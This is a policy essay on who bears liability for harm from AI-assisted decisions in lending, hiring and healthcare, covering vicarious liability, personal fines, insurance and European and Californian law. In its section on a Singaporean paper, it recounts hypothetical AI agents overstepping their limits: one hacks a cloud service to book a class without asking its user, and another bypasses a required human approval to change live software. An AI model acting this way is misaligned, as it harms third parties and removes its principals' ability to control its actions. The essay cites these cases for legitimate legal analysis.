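If the head of recruitment could lose a bonus over a ratio of 0.67, they might find it safest never to calculate one, or not to collect the necessary data. An employer could avoid this by penalising a failure to test or to act on the results, instead of a bad ratio. Raising women's scores until the ratio reached 0.8 would be unlawful, because federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores by sex or race. The head of recruitment would have to find out which criterion caused the gap and whether the job required it.

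Testing would also produce false alarms. An employer that made 40 independent comparisons across jobs and groups, using the usual 5 per cent threshold, could expect about two apparent gaps even if its software were fair. A rule that punished every gap would therefore punish careful testers most. It would be fairer to expect employers to check again on new applicants and make changes if the gap persisted.

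Recruiters still deserve some blame for what they can control. A recruiter who overrides the software to keep women off a shortlist has made a personal choice, and one who hears repeated complaints and does not pass them on has withheld information that the head of recruitment needs.

A head of recruitment who is personally responsible for the software's decisions might return to human screening, which New York's audit rule does not cover. That could hurt the applicants the rule is meant to protect. The participants in the Washington experiment showed no significant racial preference without AI, but in a 2004 field experiment, real American employers gave 50 per cent more callbacks to CVs with white-sounding names than to those with Black-sounding names. If employers had to calculate the same ratios for human screening, the head of recruitment could not avoid scrutiny by giving up the software.

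## Dividing exposure among operator, firm and developer

A loan officer or recruiter who harms someone through a bad decision can seldom afford to compensate them. Courts in most countries therefore let the victim collect from the employer. Lawmakers must still decide whether the employee should also face a penalty, and how much of the cost the software's developer should pay.

### Why the employer usually pays

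Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The victim can normally sue the employee, the employer or both, but cannot collect the same damages twice. Suppose a loan officer carelessly emails a borrower's bank details to a stranger, who steals $80,000. The officer has only $10,000 in savings, so the borrower sues the bank.

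Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, explains the problems that could arise if only the officer were liable. An officer who cannot pay $80,000 has too little reason to be careful. The bank escapes part of the cost of its officers' mistakes, so lending looks cheaper than it is and the bank lends too much. The bank could even gain by giving its riskiest work to people without savings. An officer who could pay would bear a risk that the bank's shareholders can spread more easily, and would want higher wages for it.

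Employers often have a right to reclaim the damages from the employee, but Sykes cites older research showing that they rarely do. In the 1957 English case *Lister v Romford Ice*, an insurer used the employer's right to recover damages from a lorry driver who had reversed into his father, a workmate. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless they had evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct.

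Vicarious liability is hard to apply to automated decisions because it depends on a person having done wrong. If a credit model causes harm and no employee was careless, the victim must show that the bank itself was at fault, for example because it chose or supervised the model badly. The victim's lawyer may find it easier to prove that a reviewer approved an obvious error. The reviewer's conduct can then become the centre of the case, even though the victim is seeking compensation from the bank.

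Lawyers also have a reason to accuse the firm directly. *Vicarious Windfalls* reports three experiments about a lawsuit over toxic harm. Mock jurors were less likely to hold companies liable vicariously and awarded lower punitive damages against them than against the person who did the harm. A lawyer who wants a large award may therefore have a better chance by showing that the bank gave its reviewers an impossible caseload.

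### When a personal penalty helps

If the firm pays for all the harm, it already has a reason to make its employees careful. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state should add a penalty when the firm cannot punish an employee severely enough. A firm can dismiss employees or withhold pay, but they can find other jobs, and a civil judgment against them is hard to collect. The state can collect more, partly because it can threaten to jail people who do not pay a fine.

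In their example, an accident does $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4 per cent if the employee is careless and 1 per cent if they take care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 of effort and reduces expected harm by $15,000, so it is worthwhile. The employee will take the job only if they expect to earn at least $30,000 after the cost of any effort.

The firm's harshest punishment is to withhold the whole wage after an accident. The wage would have to be $32,323 to attract a careful employee. Care reduces the chance of losing it by only three percentage points, which is worth $970 to the employee. Since care costs them $2,000, they do not take it. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, the wage rises to $33,333 and the employee has $133,333 at stake. Care is then worth $4,000 to them, which is more than it costs.

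| Firm's liability | Employee's fine | Does the employee take care? | Firm's expected cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | None | No | $50,000 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | Yes | $38,000 |
| $400,000 | $100,000 | Yes | $37,000 |

The firm gains from the fine even though it has to pay higher wages. The last row reduces the firm's liability by the amount of the fine. Otherwise, the firm would in effect pay for part of the harm twice and charge too much for its product. By the same arithmetic, a fine of $34,000 would be just enough to make the employee take care.

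This is a good argument for personal exposure, but it depends on the employee being able to prevent accidents. Suppose a reviewer with 72 seconds per file can reduce the probability of an accident only from 4 to 3.8 per cent. The $2,000 of effort now saves $1,000 of expected harm. A fine large enough to produce that effort would be wasteful, and a smaller one would only raise wages.

Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence but hold the firm strictly liable. Careful employees then pay nothing, while the firm's prices still reflect the harm that remains. They acknowledge that mistakes by courts weaken the case for personal sanctions, because employees may become too cautious or avoid useful work. Courts could easily make such mistakes about AI, since an error that took an expert a week to find may look obvious at trial.

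The need for outside penalties also depends on what the employer can see. Sykes argues that if an employer can easily observe whether someone is careful, it can order them to be careful and reward or dismiss them accordingly. A bank can see how long a reviewer had a file open and which documents they read, though not how hard they thought. It knows less about whether its head of lending asked a vendor the right questions. This suggests that public penalties are more useful for executives than for reviewers, whom the bank already watches closely.

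A personal penalty may also help when the firm cannot pay. The owner of a small AI vendor could collect the profits in good years and let the company go bankrupt after a disaster. Putting the owner's other assets at risk would reduce that temptation, though owners often have too little to pay a judgment either. Compulsory insurance would protect victims better.

An alternative is to increase the firm's penalties when it escapes liability for most of its errors. Polinsky and Shavell would set the penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable. If a lender is held liable for only one in 20 wrongful refusals, each doing $5,000 of harm, it would pay $100,000 for that one. But Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from monitoring for misconduct. A law firm or medical practice may therefore need a more moderate penalty than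 this formula implies.

### Indemnity and insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance pays for many claims against the people who run a company, and reimburses the company if it has indemnified them. Professional indemnity insurance covers negligent professional work, such as bad advice to a client. Both usually pay legal costs, but neither normally covers proven fraud, and the law often forbids insuring against fines. A front-line reviewer may not be covered by a directors' policy and would then have to rely on the employer. California requires employers to reimburse employees for losses that result directly from doing their jobs.

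Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional policies, covering claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers can offer such wording without putting it in many policies, so it does not show how many executives have lost cover.

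An insurance exclusion increases personal exposure regardless of who controls the system. An executive at a large bank can still rely on the bank's indemnity, while an equally careful executive at a struggling vendor might have neither insurance nor an employer able to pay.

Polinsky and Shavell would allow both indemnity and insurance, as long as the employee's liability and the firm's add up to the harm. In their view, deterrence does not require a ban on indemnity, because a firm that indemnifies its staff bears the full cost of any carelessness that results. It will therefore indemnify them only if relieving them of the risk is worth more than that cost. The argument fails if the firm does not pay for most of its errors. A lender that is rarely held liable for wrongful refusals can, at little cost to itself, promise to protect the executive who approved the model.

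An insurer's conditions can replace some of the deterrent that insurance removes. Suppose a lender pays $400,000 a year for cover, and the insurer offers a $100,000 discount if the lender re-examines a random sample of decisions each month. The sampling costs $60,000 a year, so the lender saves $40,000 by doing it, whether or not its executives worry about a lawsuit. The insurer must be able to verify the sampling and expect it to reduce claims by enough to justify the discount. If refused customers rarely make claims, the insurer would have little reason to offer a discount for finding wrongful refusals.

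### The developer's share in Europe and California

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must first write it into their own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, the most recent in July 2026, and twelve more countries as having draft laws.

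Suppose a hospital uses AI software that misses a patient's brain bleed, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient can claim against the developer without proving carelessness, but must prove that the software was defective and caused the injury. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A single missed bleed may not prove a defect, since nobody expects such software to be perfect.

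The Directive eases the patient's burden of proof. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The developer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

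If the radiologist was careless too, the developer must still pay the patient in full, so it has less to gain by blaming the radiologist. The developer also cannot limit the patient's rights by contract. National law determines whether the developer can recover part of the money from the hospital. A hospital that substantially modifies the software and then puts it into service can itself become liable as a manufacturer.

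The European Union's directive offers much less protection in lending and hiring. It covers death, personal injury, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A customer denied a loan because of a faulty credit score, or an applicant denied a job interview, has normally suffered none of these.

A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and an AI output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* notes that liability remains mainly a matter for national law. Someone refused a loan may therefore have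 to prove fault with less help than an injured patient receives.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is narrower. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Much like the tribunal's decision in the Air Canada case, it prevents a company from treating its software as an independent wrongdoer.

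AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming the AI, but it does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that someone else was at fault. A developer can therefore argue that a lender's reviewer should have caught the error. Jurors may find this argument persuasive, because people in Avery's experiments put most of the fault on a driver who had only moments to take over from an AI.

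### When an agent does something nobody expected

In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, the conclusions of a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. The paper applies ordinary negligence law to a hypothetical case. Alice tells her AI assistant to book a class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before taking any sensitive or high-impact action. A cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance. The assistant reasons that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the service, causing a longer outage and leaking other customers' data.

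The group started from what each party controlled:

- The model's developer could train it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could disclose its known weaknesses.
- The company that built the assistant could test it, limit its access and provide a way for users to approve actions.
- Alice could give sensible instructions, which she did. The group suggested judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person should have to watch the assistant constantly.
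- The cloud company could secure its servers, and had taken industry-standard measures.

If the operator, firm and developer all took reasonable care, negligence law could leave the victims with the loss. Some members replied that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so companies that release them should be taken to have accepted that risk. But according to the paper, foreseeability would probably remain an obstacle to compensation unless victims could point to a defined type of harm that a company should have expected. The majority thought existing common law could handle many cases, although claimants would struggle to find out what had gone wrong.

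The group also considered strict liability. One company could compensate the victim first and then recover money from the others. Lawmakers could cap the amount or limit the rule to high-risk uses. Members were divided, and the paper makes no policy recommendations. At the launch of an earlier Singaporean framework for agents, the minister, Josephine Teo, had said it was "too early" to settle how to assign liability for an agent's errors. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents* reports that she still expected companies to assign responsibilities internally.

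Strict liability would mostly preserve the incentive to test, because vendors with fewer failures would pay less. Some members objected that it would treat careful and careless companies alike, and the Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, by an executive at Singapore's government technology agency, even claims that the incentive to test properly would disappear. But suppose two vendors each complete a million tasks a year, and every serious failure costs $100,000. The vendor that skips testing has 20 failures and pays $2 million, while the one that tests has two and pays $200,000. Testing therefore saves money if it costs less than $1.8 million a year. The objection is stronger for users, who may become careless if someone else always pays, and for vendors that would go bankrupt whether or not they tested.

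### Frontier developers and their officers

Rules for developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly place duties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and developers must report certain serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but SB 53 does not require a named officer to certify the framework or create a separate penalty for such an officer.

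The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to naming people. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to divide responsibility for severe risks among their managers and governing bodies. The EU AI Act's fines for developers of such models still fall on the company. Unlike a British bank's senior managers, the people given this responsibility do not need a regulator's approval, and the code creates no personal fine or industry ban for them.

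Executives decide when to release a model and how much testing to finish first, so there is a reasonable case for holding them personally liable. But damages would be a poor way to deter a disaster that costs more than the company and its executives own. A duty to complete specified tests before release, with a penalty for skipping them or lying about the results, would apply even if no disaster followed. Enforcing it would require a regulator that can tell a serious test from a superficial one.

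### Whom to name and what they must control

A lender that buys a credit model has at least four parties to consider: the reviewer who signs decisions, the model owner who monitors its performance, the executive who approves the model and sets the caseload, and the vendor. Despite the title, the model owner is an employee of the lender.

Naming one person as responsible prevents the others from assuming that someone else is checking. But making one person responsible for the whole system creates a convenient scapegoat and may make everyone else less careful. It is probably better to name one person for each important decision, such as buying the model, setting the caseload and running the monthly tests. This requires more administration, which a small lender may find hard to justify.

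The named person also needs the power to act. IMDA describes an AI agent that was supposed to get approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone, before changing a company's live software. The agent bypassed the requirement because he was away. He was formally the human in the loop but had no chance to intervene. It makes more sense to question whoever gave the agent enough access to bypass him.

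Under a strict control test, managers can avoid responsibility by making sure they lack authority. The head of lending, for example, might leave all questions about the model to a committee that meets twice a year. One remedy is to make the person who withholds authority answer for the result. If the model owner asks for power to suspend refusals and the executive says no, the executive becomes responsible for the resulting delay.

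### Choosing the standard and the penalty

Outcome accountability is simple and leaves people free to find the best way to prevent errors. It suits the lender and the vendor, which handle enough cases for luck to average out. It is less fair to a reviewer, who may sign a disastrous loan after doing everything right.

Process accountability protects that reviewer, and the lender can discourage empty paperwork by asking for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the work. For example, it could require a model owner to report the repayment rate on a small random sample of loans that the model would have refused, rather than accept a signed statement that "appropriate monitoring took place".

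For routine tasks, a small, prompt penalty can work better than a large, remote one. Suppose the monthly test takes effort that the model owner values at $500. A 50 per cent chance of losing a $2,000 bonus next month is an expected loss of $1,000, so they run the test. A 1 per cent chance of losing a job worth $40,000 to them is an expected loss of only $400, and they may discount it further because years may pass before anyone finds out.

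Small penalties are too weak to deter an executive who expects a large bonus for launching early. The lender could hold back half of that bonus for three years and reduce it if tests were skipped or known problems continued. The delay gives errors that develop slowly time to appear. But people may care less about money they will not receive for years, and an executive close to leaving may have little to lose unless the rule also covers former staff.

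### Reporting and limits on indemnity

The reviewer and the model owner most need protection for honest reports, because they are likely to notice a flaw first. The lender could copy the American aviation rule that waives penalties for honest mistakes reported within ten days. Customers would keep their right to compensation even when an employee's penalty is waived.

Lawsuits could still discourage reporting. A customer's lawyer could obtain internal reports and use them to show that the lender knew about a flaw. Managers who fear this may tell staff to discuss problems by phone. Keeping reports secret would encourage reporting but make victims' cases harder to prove. A compromise is to let victims see the technical facts while withholding the names of people who reported in good faith.

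Indemnity should depend on how much control each person has. The lender should pay for the reviewer's honest mistakes, including legal costs, since it decides how much time the reviewer has. It should also pay the executive's legal costs until a regulator or court reaches a decision, because an innocent person needs a defence. Reimbursing a fine for a proven failure would defeat much of the fine's purpose. But banning reimbursement is an imperfect solution, because the lender can raise salaries in advance to cover the risk, as happens in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

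If the lender pays the vendor $300,000 a year for the model and their contract caps damages at one year's fees, the vendor would bear at most a tenth of a $3 million loss. Vendors would charge more for a higher cap, and some would refuse it. At a minimum, the cap should not apply if the vendor hides poor test results, since the lender cannot protect itself against problems it was never told about.

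### Which failures each should answer for

In all the cases below, the lender should compensate customers first. Customers should not have to work out which employee or supplier caused the problem.

| Failure | Who should answer | Suitable consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has 12 minutes per file but approves a batch unopened | Reviewer | A warning, then dismissal if it continues |
| The reviewer misses a forged payslip in a 72-second check | Executive who set the caseload | Reduced bonus, and a lower caseload |
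| Nobody runs the monthly test that would have revealed a flaw | Model owner, if they had the time and data | Prompt loss of part of a bonus |
| The model owner reports a flaw and the executive keeps the model running | Executive | Loss of deferred pay, and a fine or ban if serious |
| The vendor hides poor results for people with short credit histories | Vendor, and the officer who knowingly approved the false report | Uncapped damages, and a personal penalty for the deception |
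| A flaw appears that no reasonable test would have found | Lender, and the vendor as their contract provides | Compensation, with no individual penalty |

Several rows can apply to one flaw. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 30 customers a month for ten months, and each loses $5,000, a total of $1.5 million. The vendor hid the flaw, and the lender could not reasonably have found it in the first two months. The model owner then skipped the tests for four months. A test in the seventh month revealed the problem, but the executive waited until the end of the tenth to switch the model off.

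| Period | Customers refused | Loss | Main failure within the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | 60 | $300,000 | None |
| Months 3–6 | 120 | $600,000 | Model owner skipped the tests |
| Months 7–10 | 120 | $600,000 | Executive kept the model running |

The lender pays the $1.5 million and should recover at least the first $300,000 from the vendor. It is harder to settle how much of the rest the lender should recover. Full recovery would give it less reason to run its own tests, while no recovery would let a vendor profit from hiding flaws whenever its customers were careless. The lender and vendor could share the later losses, with the vendor's share highest where it lied.

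Neither employee should have to repay $600,000, which would bankrupt most people and might frighten their successors into refusing doubtful applicants. Their penalties should depend on what they knew and could have done, so the executive, who knew about the harm and could stop it, should face the larger one. The reviewers who signed the 300 refusals should pay nothing if their files showed no sign of the flaw. If a reviewer had recognised the pattern in the third month and reported it, the lender could have avoided most of the loss. The lender should reward such a report even if the reviewer had signed some of the earlier refusals.
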